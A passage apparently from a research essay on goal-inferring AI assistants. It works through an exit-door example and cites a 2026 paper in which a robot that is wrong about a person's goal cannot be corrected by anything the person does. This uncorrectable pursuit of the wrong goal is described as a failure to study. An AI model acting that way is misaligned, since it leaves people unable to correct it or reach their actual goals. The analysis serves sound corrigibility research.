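Here *q*(*g*) is the probability the assistant gives to goal *g*. A designer could set how far the assistant serves the person's actual goal, from ignoring it to mainly serving it, by changing how quickly the assistant learns and forgets.

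Weighting goals by their probability can lead the assistant to open the door even if the exit is absorbing. If the assistant gives probability *q* to the exit and divides the rest equally among the seven places, a person who has left has a sum of *q*, and a person locked in has about 0.98 × (1 − *q*). If the person would leave at once and the assistant's discount factor is 0.9, it opens the door when *q* is above about 0.48. Equal weights make *q* 0.125, which is too low. To open the door, the assistant must therefore think the exit is about as likely to be the person's goal as the seven places combined.

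The weights could come from general statistics about people's goals instead of from watching the individual. In the 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham consider fixed weights for how plausible each goal is in general, though they apply them only to dividing resources between two people. General statistics could lead the assistant to allow a common final step, such as leaving an office in the evening, but they would not help someone with an unusual goal, such as the employee who wants to post a letter of resignation.

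To help that person, the assistant has to infer what they want, and it can be wrong. Du and colleagues' goal-inferring assistant, for example, put a block on the real goal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) shows that a person can be unable to correct such a mistake. In one example, a robot helps a person build one of two block structures. If the robot initially assigns a probability above two-thirds to the wrong structure, nothing the person can do will stop it from building that one. The paper attributes the problem to a common way of inferring goals, which assumes that people choose the best actions for their goal. If every action that suits the real goal also suits the wrong one, the evidence can shift the robot's belief only by a limited amount.

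The same thing can happen at the exit door. A person who tries the shut door stays where they are, as does a person who is happy there. If the assistant sees only positions, it can rule out the other six places but can't tell these two people apart. Suppose it initially thought the person was twice as likely to want their present place as the exit. Its belief in the exit then stays at one-third however long they push, which is too low for it to open the door. To get out, the person needs another way to tell the assistant what they want, such as saying so, and the assistant must be able to understand it.
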